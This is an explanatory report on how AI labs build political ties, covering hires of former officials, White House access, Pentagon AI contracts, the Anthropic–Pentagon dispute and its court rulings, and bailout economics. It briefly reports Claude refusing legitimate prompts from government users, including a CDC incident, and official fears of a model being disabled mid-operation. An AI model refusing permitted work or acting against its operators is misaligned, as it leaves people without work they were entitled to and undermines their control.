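A lab that hires a former official gets someone who knows how an agency works and whom to call there. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dean Ball, a former senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between labs and governments.

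OpenAI has also hired people who worked for Democrats. A timeline in Claw Times, citing NPR, lists Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, who worked on the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories. It also lists Sasha Baker, who became OpenAI's head of national security policy after advising the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and serving as deputy chief of staff to Obama's defence secretary Ashton Carter. Two former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, are registered lobbyists for the company.

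Anthropic first built ties with Democrats. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) names four former Biden officials at the company, including Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that these hires annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. In 2025 the company nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, then changed its mind and promoted Sarah Heck.

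In February 2026, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). The article notes that the board also includes Netflix founder Reed Hastings, who with his wife has given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years. By October, Anthropic had hired at least two former Trump officials that year and OpenAI at least three, according to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report. The second official Anthropic hired became its head of frontier compute strategy.

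Anthropic hired its head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group of four that exists to hold the company to its public mission (The Next Web, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). He brings useful diplomatic experience, but until recently he helped supervise the company that now employs him.

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 98 former senior Biden officials who have joined AI companies. The group campaigns against such moves, and it counts chip makers, consultancies and investors as AI companies, as well as labs. The tracker has no comparable count for banks or drug companies, so it can't show whether AI companies hire unusually many officials. The group accepts that the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service may have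 pushed some of them out of government.

The best evidence on whether companies pay such people for their skill or their contacts comes from *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), which studied lobbyists who had worked for US senators. When a senator leaves office, a former aide who lobbies keeps their knowledge of law and procedure but loses one powerful contact. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found that the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average, and that the drop was immediate and long-lasting. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, and the drop also appeared in a small group of cases in which the senator left unexpectedly, according to an earlier version of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

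Clients were therefore paying about a quarter of the fee for access to one senator. The rest may reflect the lobbyist's skill or other contacts. The study measures what clients paid, so it shows that they valued the connection but not whether it got them better policy.

The same logic suggests that a lab's hires lose some of their value when the people they know change jobs, even if the president stays. In June 2026, David Sacks, who had led the White House's work on AI, was stepping back from day-to-day involvement, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence shifting to a wider group, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

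Anthropic's experience that spring shows how little a single hire may achieve. In March, after the company refused to allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence systems. Its relations with the administration then improved, and The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* suggested that hiring Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, might have helped. But Anthropic was also briefing officials on Mythos, a powerful new model, which gave the government its own reason to talk to the company. In June, Lutnick still imposed export controls on Anthropic.

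### Personal access

Lab leaders build some of these ties themselves. After Trump won the 2024 election, Altman made his largest direct political contribution, $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Altman also gave the legal maximum to several Republican members of Congress.

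An inaugural gift comes after the election, so it can't help a candidate win. A donor may enjoy the event or the publicity, but a company mostly gains goodwill. Every large lab can afford to give the same amount, though one that declines may stand out.

On 29 September 2026 Trump also met AI executives at the White House and then spoke to the press with them. A photograph of the event in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) shows Amodei beside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, about six months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such an invitation probably reflects a company's importance more than its political friendships.

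Brown and Huang (2020) estimated the value of such meetings in *All the president's friends*, using White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015, during Barack Obama's presidency. The logs include 2,286 visits by top executives, according to Conversable Economist's *Corporate Benefits from White House Visits* (2017). In an early version of the study, summarised by CFO, companies earned an abnormal return of about 0.87% from ten days before a visit to forty days after it. Most of the gain came from meetings with the president and his top aides, and cancelled visits had no significant effect.

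The companies also won more contracts afterwards and received more favourable news about regulation. In the Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang assume a 12% profit margin and calculate that the extra contracts added about 0.09% to the average company's value, only roughly a tenth of the total gain. The rest might come from lighter regulation, better information about policy, or investors' belief that the company had powerful political allies.

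The main weakness is again selection, since companies that are doing well get more invitations. The result for cancelled visits helps, because those companies were also important enough to be invited. But a visit may be cancelled because a company is in trouble, and the two groups would then differ for that reason.

Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so if the 0.87% estimate applied to them, it would amount to about $8.7 billion per company. But the estimate is an average for listed companies that visited at different times. When the leaders of all the main labs attend the same event, the companies that lose out are those that weren't invited.

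A government post gives much more exclusive access. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the White House, and the firm's founders later financed Leading the Future. Musk led the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, from January to May 2025 while he owned xAI. He was therefore helping to reorganise agencies that buy technology and oversee businesses, and he had a large financial interest in both activities. The White House said he would step aside if a conflict of interest arose, which left much of the judgement to him.

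In Faccio's data, ties through major shareholders and close relationships with top politicians were associated with the largest market shares. Of all the labs' owners, Musk came closest to having such ties. It is harder to say how much his government post helped xAI, because his rocket company, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was already a major government contractor, and his wealth would have given him access to the president without an official role. He also fell out with Trump publicly within days of leaving.

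### What the labs say they want

Anthropic describes its political work as informing people in government. It is starting a "presidential engagement" programme before the 2028 election, and told Forlini that it wants serious candidates in both parties to understand AI and the case for governing it well. The billionaires who fund groups such as Leading the Future say they want to keep the United States from losing the AI race to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

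Some of this spending supports regulation, though critics often treat all of it as an attempt to avoid regulation. In the Bores race, more money went to supporting the author of a safety law than to attacking him. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has also endorsed a bill that would require developers to report on safety and would fine those that break the rules.

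Other critics accept that Anthropic wants regulation but suspect its motives. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies don't need to capture AI regulation because they created it.

The bill that Anthropic endorsed doesn't fit this suspicion well, because its reporting duties fall on developers with high revenue and wouldn't directly burden small ones. It could still help Anthropic if the company already did most of what the bill requires and a large rival did not. But Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations aligned with Anthropic's camp rather than with their own executives. Many of these employees would presumably lose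 money if regulation gave Anthropic an advantage, which makes a sincere concern about safety more plausible.

A political tie can do harm even when the motives behind it are good. Legislators who win with Public First's help have as much reason to take Anthropic's calls as those who win with Leading the Future's help have to take Brockman's. Those calls could as easily be about a contract as about a safety law.

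## Government contracts

Officials who buy for the government spend public money, so an official who overpays a friend's company usually bears none of the cost. Most governments therefore require officials to advertise purchases, compare bids and keep records. A well-connected company can still gain an advantage at several points in this process.

### Where favour can enter a purchase

Before bidding opens, an official writes a specification of what the product must do and who may supply it. One detail can rule out every company but the favoured one. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) describes how this works in Brazilian towns, where the mayor appoints the officials who write the requirements and can also declare an emergency to avoid the usual bidding.

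Officials then choose among the bidders. If the lowest price wins automatically, they have little room to favor a bidder. For complicated products they also score quality and experience, and honest people can disagree about those scores. The price is hard to judge when there is nothing to compare it with, and 30% to 40% of municipal purchasing in Brazil goes through tenders with a single bidder.

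Finally, connections can help a company after the contract is signed, because buyer and supplier often change the terms as work proceeds. Suppose a company without connections offers to do a job for $100 million. A connected rival wins with a bid of $90 million, and a friendly official later approves $20 million of extra work that both had expected from the start. The government pays $10 million more than the first company's offer, even though its records show that the lowest bidder won.

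Brogaard, Denes and Duchin studied what happened to US federal contractors when a politician they were connected to suddenly died or resigned. They found that connected firms tended to bid low and then negotiate more money, later deadlines and better incentives. Studies that count only the contracts a firm wins, or the price at signing, will miss this kind of favour.

### Evidence from procurement records

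When control of Congress changes party, the value of a company's political ties changes even though the company itself does not. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) sorted listed American companies by whether their directors had ties to Republicans or Democrats, then compared the companies' federal contracts before and after the 1994 elections, when Republicans won both the House and the Senate. Companies with Republican boards won substantially more contract money afterwards, and companies with Democratic boards won less. The difference remained when they controlled for industry and other company characteristics. But this is only one change of power, and a new majority also changes what the government buys, which could favour companies with Republican directors for reasons unrelated to their boards.

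The surge in US defence spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 offers a different test, because companies could hardly have built up their lobbying in advance to profit from a war nobody expected. Defence and other discretionary spending had grown at similar rates until the 2003 fiscal year, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) found that firms that lobbied won defence contracts about one-third larger than those of firms that did not. The pattern was similar for campaign donations and board ties.

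Ağca and Igan state that their data can't establish cause. Companies that lobby the Pentagon often know its needs best, and they might have won larger contracts anyway. Two of their findings count against that explanation. The gain appeared mainly among firms with a limited ability to support the Pentagon's work efficiently, and mainly in contracts that received less scrutiny. If the lobbying firms had won on merit, the gain should have been concentrated among the most capable ones. They conclude that connections explain most of the pattern but not all of it.

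The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an early draft, Ağca and Igan (2015) reported that contracts nearly doubled in size for connected firms after the attacks and grew by less than 10% for other firms, but the published estimate is much smaller. The draft reported no similar effect at other federal agencies, which is consistent with the extra defence money making connections valuable.

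Firms also seem to lobby harder when budgets are cut. In a later paper with other researchers, Ağca and Igan studied the automatic federal budget cuts of 2013, known as sequestration. Firms with little exposure to the cuts reduced their lobbying, while heavily exposed firms maintained or increased theirs, and those that increased it won more contracts afterwards. The researchers think preferential treatment was one motive, but they can't rule out that lobbyists were also giving officials useful information.

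Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto provide stronger causal evidence by comparing firms tied to candidates in close mayoral elections in Brazil in 2008 and 2012. They counted donors, firms that had sold the campaign something, such as fuel or printed flyers, and firms whose owners belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition.

| Tie to the winning candidate | Increase in the chance of winning town contracts | Increase in contract value, as a share of the town's budget |
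|---|---|---|
| Donated to the campaign | 37% | 72% |
| Sold goods or services to the campaign | 38% | 39% |
| Owner belonged to a party in the coalition | 20% | 40% |

The gains peaked two to three years after the election and faded as the next one approached. Connected firms did not hire more people or pay more in wages, so the extra money probably went to owners, the politicians or investments other than staff.

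The three kinds of tie may work differently. Among firms that sold to campaigns in several towns, those that sold more won larger contracts, which looks like an exchange of favours. But a candidate who has bought fuel from a firm knows whether it delivers on time, so some of these contracts may reflect the candidate's experience with the firm. Larger donations did not lead to larger contracts. The data don't show which firms bid and lost, so the researchers can't tell whether connected firms won over better offers or bid more often.

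The American estimates are a better guide to AI contracts than the Brazilian ones, because small Brazilian towns have weaker controls than the US government, where losing bidders can formally challenge an award. Ağca and Igan found the largest gains when money surged and scrutiny was low, and both were true of the Pentagon's recent spending on AI.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI prototypes for military use. Each was worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms stayed mostly secret until The Intercept, a news site, sued and obtained more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes deals that involve much more than selling software.

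The labs agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, hold seminars, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of future AI. In return, they could receive test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, on which they agreed to comment. Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI.

Through this last exchange, a lab that advises the Pentagon on what AI to adopt can help shape the requirements of the next contract. Even if the advice is excellent, developers outside the group see neither the plans nor the advice. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that relying on labs to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

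The sums are small for companies of this size. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. The contract mattered more in July 2025, when the company was much smaller, but even then the money was probably not the main reason to want it.

A military contract also gives a lab an advantage over later rivals. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its Top Secret clearance and needed separate security approvals for its cloud services, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A rival that starts later has to go through the same process. Replacing a model is also slow and risky once military staff have built their work around it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk'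 Anthropic*, US forces relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of it.

The most valuable benefit of a government contract may be reputation. Banks and hospitals can't easily judge whether an AI model is secure, so they may treat military approval as a sign that it is. Losing that approval can damage a lab's business. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the Pentagon contract. The company made this forecast while trying to win a lawsuit, and its revenue has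 since grown rapidly.

The 2025 awards show little sign of favouritism among the four labs. Each award had the same ceiling, although the labs' ties to the administration differed. Musk had publicly fallen out with Trump weeks earlier, Altman had donated to the inauguration, and Anthropic was closer to Democrats. If connections mattered, they more likely gave these four labs an advantage over smaller developers.

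### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human control. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon granted Anthropic Top Secret clearance and a $200 million agreement.

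In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the limits mainly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws, so a use could be legal and still dangerous. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

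At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

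On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and a ban on any commercial activity between Anthropic and companies that do business with the military. Both gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude.

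On the same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement to put its models on classified networks. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says it prohibits using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The first two prohibitions are very close to the limits that Anthropic had been refused. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the wording ultimately permits any use the government considers legal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

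The documents don't show who is right, because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". They did reveal an earlier version of the contract that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after the reporters contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause and removed it when the company objected. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that would seldom refuse, and OpenAI rejected that term without losing the contract.

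Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In May the Pentagon announced deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI to supply products through GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). More than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the platform.

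### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them through its products. A broader 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by any person, which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

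Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee in San Francisco, heard the case on the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. She suspended all three in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned Claude's use in one, and had become hostile in the press. A government lawyer told the court that Anthropic might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software".

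Anthropic replied that it could not do this. After the Pentagon installs a model, the company can't change it, shut it down or see how staff use it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. The two limits existed only in the contract and had no technical enforcement. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

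Lin treated that loss of trust as retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment prohibits. She cited the timing, Trump's and Hegseth's language, and Michael's complaints about the press. She reasoned that officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, or discussed working with the company on Mythos. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond beforehand, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not make a supplier a risk under the 2010 law. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

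Critics thought Lin had underestimated the Pentagon's problem. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Those are reasonable grounds for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but they do not explain why the housing regulator or the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

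In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Both are Trump appointees. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's treatment of Claude as a security risk. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. On free speech, the majority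 held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

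The refusals are the majority's best evidence, although Lin was not convinced by the incident the government cited most often. In that incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A model that refuses a legitimate request at a bad moment is a hazard in war, but any lab's model could do this, and the usual remedy is to test the model or buy a different one.

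Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented on whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had already strongly criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings left this position:

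| Measure | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | President's directive | Blocked |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth's announcement | Blocked |
| Exclusion from sensitive defence systems | 2010 law | Struck down |
| Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon supply, including through contractors | 2018 law | Upheld, 2–1 |

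Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

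### Favouritism, a buyer's choice or punishment

Part of the episode was an ordinary commercial disagreement. The Pentagon wanted a product without the two limits, Anthropic would not sell one, and either was entitled to walk away. Hegseth's January order applied the same demand to every AI supplier. The Pentagon also had a serious argument on principle, since elected leaders and the law, not a company's executives, should decide how a country fights. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but objected to having its own product used for two of them.

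The measures that followed went much further than a refusal to buy, since a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms doesn't normally try to stop the supplier's other customers from dealing with it. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulatory law, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security law instead. Together with the public insults and the friendly email of 4 March, this makes punishment the most convincing explanation for the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. The appeals ruling does not contradict this, because it concerned only the designation under the 2018 law. It is less clear whether that designation was also punishment. The two courts interpreted much the same events differently, and the appeals judges were more willing to defer to the military in wartime.

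The evidence that the Pentagon favoured OpenAI is weaker. The timing looks bad, and OpenAI appears to have secured limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic was refused. In his leaked memo, Amodei said Anthropic was treated as it was partly because it had not supported Trump. But Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified work, and the government says it needed a supplier that accepted its terms. If the redacted section of OpenAI's contract makes the company's limits enforceable, the case for favouritism becomes much stronger. If it only restates existing law, OpenAI merely accepted a condition that Anthropic had rejected.

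No other lab made the same public refusal, so it is impossible to know whether a better-connected one would have escaped punishment. Based on the studies of board ties, Anthropic should have gained some benefit from Liddell, who joined its board in the same month that Hegseth cut the company off, but his contacts were evidently not enough to protect it in an open quarrel with the president.

The administration was also divided over Anthropic. While the White House warmed to the company in the spring because of Mythos, Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" before Congress, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. By September, Lutnick, who had imposed the June export controls, was making comments that seemed friendlier to the company, and a top Pentagon official responded by reaffirming the blacklist, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic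 blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). A useful product seems to have helped Anthropic more than political connections did, though only with the parts of government that wanted the product.

Other suppliers have reason to worry even if they never plan to criticise the Pentagon. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In the San Francisco case, however, the government's lawyers had said that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.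 A cautious contractor may still find it simpler to buy from someone else, so a lab can lose business that the designation does not prohibit.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic is arguing its own case, but if the ruling stands, a lab that sells to the military will have more to lose from a quarrel with whoever holds the post. Friendly relations would then be useful protection, even for a lab that expects no special favours.

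## Bailouts, loans and public investment

A company can profit from the chance of a government rescue without ever needing one, because lenders charge less to a borrower they expect the state to save. The company can get these lower rates years before any crisis.

### How an expected rescue lowers borrowing costs

Suppose a company has a probability $p$ of defaulting on its debt in any year, and its lenders would then lose a fraction $L$ of the money it owes them. The government might step in and repay them in full, with probability $g$. To cover the loss they expect, lenders charge more than the interest rate on safe debt. The extra is called the spread, and it is roughly

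$$\text{spread} \approx p \times L \times (1-g)$$

If $p$ is 4%, $L$ is 60% and nobody expects a rescue, the spread is 2.4%. If lenders see a 50% chance of a rescue, $g$ is 0.5 and the spread falls to 1.2%, which saves the company $600 million a year on $50 billion of debt. Real spreads are somewhat higher, because lenders also lose interest in a default and want compensation for bearing risk.

Taxpayers bear the cost. In this example, they face a 2% chance each year of having to cover a $30 billion loss. That averages $600 million a year, the same amount the company saves.

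The riskiest borrowers gain most from an expected rescue. A company with a default probability of 0.5% would save only $75 million a year on the same debt. An expected rescue also makes taking risks cheaper, since a protected company can double its default probability from 4% to 8% and still pay the same 2.4% as an unprotected company with a 4% default probability.

A political connection helps only if it raises $g$. Governments also rescue companies because they employ many people or supply something essential, and an equally important rival without political connections would benefit just as much from this.

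### Whom governments rescue

Faccio and colleagues used their 450 pairs of connected and unconnected companies to try to isolate the effect of connections. They searched news reports from 1997 to 2002 for cases where a government gave a company in financial trouble cash, new capital, cheap loans, guarantees or tax relief. Governments rescued 51 of the connected companies (11.3%) and 20 of the others (4.4%). Profits over the period were similar in the two groups, which suggests that connected companies did not get into trouble more often.

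The gap in bailout rates between connected companies and others is smaller, but remains, after adjusting for size, profits, debt and other differences. In countries that received no loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, the model predicts bailouts for 4.9% of connected companies and 2.2% of others. In countries that received such loans, the figures are 18.8% and 9.2%.

The evidence is thinner for the kinds of ties that AI labs have. About 20 of the 31 extra rescues involved companies, mostly in Asia, that earlier scholars had identified as connected. Governments rescued four of the 57 companies tied to a politician through a relative or close friendship, and four of their unconnected peers. Only ten of the connected companies were American, and one of those was rescued.

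The rescues of connected companies also worked out worse. Two years after the rescue, the connected companies' return on assets was 6.2 percentage points below that of their matched peers, while the unconnected companies had caught up with theirs. From two years before the rescue to two years after it, debt rose from 38% to 52% of assets at the connected companies and fell from 31% to 26% at the unconnected ones. Lenders may have taken the rescue as proof that the political connection worked. But only about 15 unconnected companies had data for the whole period, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

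The American bank rescue of 2008 is a closer guide to how Washington behaves. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, studied the largest part of it, in which the Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. About 80% of the eligible listed companies applied, and political ties made no reliable difference to who did. They did make a difference to who got approval:

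| Connection | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 9.1 points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying one standard deviation higher, adjusted for company size | 7.6 points |
| Campaign donations one standard deviation higher, adjusted for company size | 5.0 points |

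To test for selection effects, they looked at ties that should not have helped. Links to regulators that ended before the programme, lobbying of unrelated agencies and donations to losing challengers all had little effect. They also tested whether connections simply gave officials better information, in which case the connected banks should have been good investments. But after the programme, the best-connected quarter of recipients had quarterly stock returns 1.4 percentage points lower than the least-connected quarter, though the two groups had performed similarly before it.

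Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, points out that risky banks may both lobby more and need more help. To avoid this selection effect, he applied the close-election method to 2008 races decided by a margin of 1% or less. A candidate's narrow win raised a connected firm's bailout by about 13%. He left out firms that received no bailout, so the finding applies only to how much money recipients got. It also depends on a small number of politicians, because few races are that close.

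Together these studies make a good case that connections changed the outcome of some decisions in 2008, but they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen to a failing AI lab. The Treasury was choosing among hundreds of similar banks, and Duchin and Sosyura left out the very large banks that received the first investments because of their national importance. A frontier lab in trouble would be more like one of those very large banks, with the president deciding a single case in public.

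### Loans from friendly banks

A government that owns banks can help politically connected firms at any time, not only in a crisis. In *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, Khwaja and Mian (2005) examined every corporate loan in Pakistan from 1996 to 2002, covering more than 90,000 firms. They counted a firm as politically connected if one of its directors had run for office. These firms borrowed 45% more than other firms and had default rates 50% higher.

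Only government banks gave this preference, even when the same firm also borrowed from private banks, so the firm's own qualities can't easily explain it. The preference grew when the politician won an election. Khwaja and Mian attribute it to politicians' power to have bank officers promoted or transferred. Government banks with an explicit social mission showed no political bias, which is evidence against the idea that the banks were supporting risky but socially useful projects. Khwaja and Mian estimate that the preference cost the economy between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year, mostly because firms invested the money badly.

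In another emerging market, banks did seem to want something in return. *The Political Economy of Bank Lending* uses cases where the chairmanship of a senate committee passed to a senator from another state, which changed firms' political connections for reasons unrelated to the firms. Connected firms got larger and longer loans at lower spreads, with less collateral, and defaulted more often. The banks that made these loans then received more business from government borrowers, who were safer customers.

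The US government doesn't own the large commercial banks, so the Pakistani mechanism doesn't transfer directly to AI labs. The second mechanism could, because a bank that wants government business might lend at a lower rate to a politically connected company. There is no comparable evidence for AI companies.

### The debt behind AI

Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028, and the big technology companies' own cash would cover about half. The bank expected most of the rest to come from lenders, including $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

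Labs often leave the borrowing for data centres to other companies. A cloud company or property developer builds the data centre, the lab signs a long contract to use it, and the builder borrows against that contract. If the lab failed, the builder would lose its main customer and might default. Lenders would therefore charge the builder less interest if they expected the government to rescue the lab. The lab would gain only if the builder passed on the saving in lower charges.

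Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, according to an EconoTimes article on its third-quarter results. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although its revenue is growing quickly.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said such guarantees could "really drop the cost of the financing", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*. A guarantee raises $g$ in the formula.

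Friar also said that a guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more against its equity, Storyboard18 reported. Suppose lenders will finance 60% of a $10 billion data centre, leaving its owners to provide $4 billion. If a guarantee persuades lenders to finance 80%, the owners need only $2 billion, so they could build two such data centres with their $4 billion.

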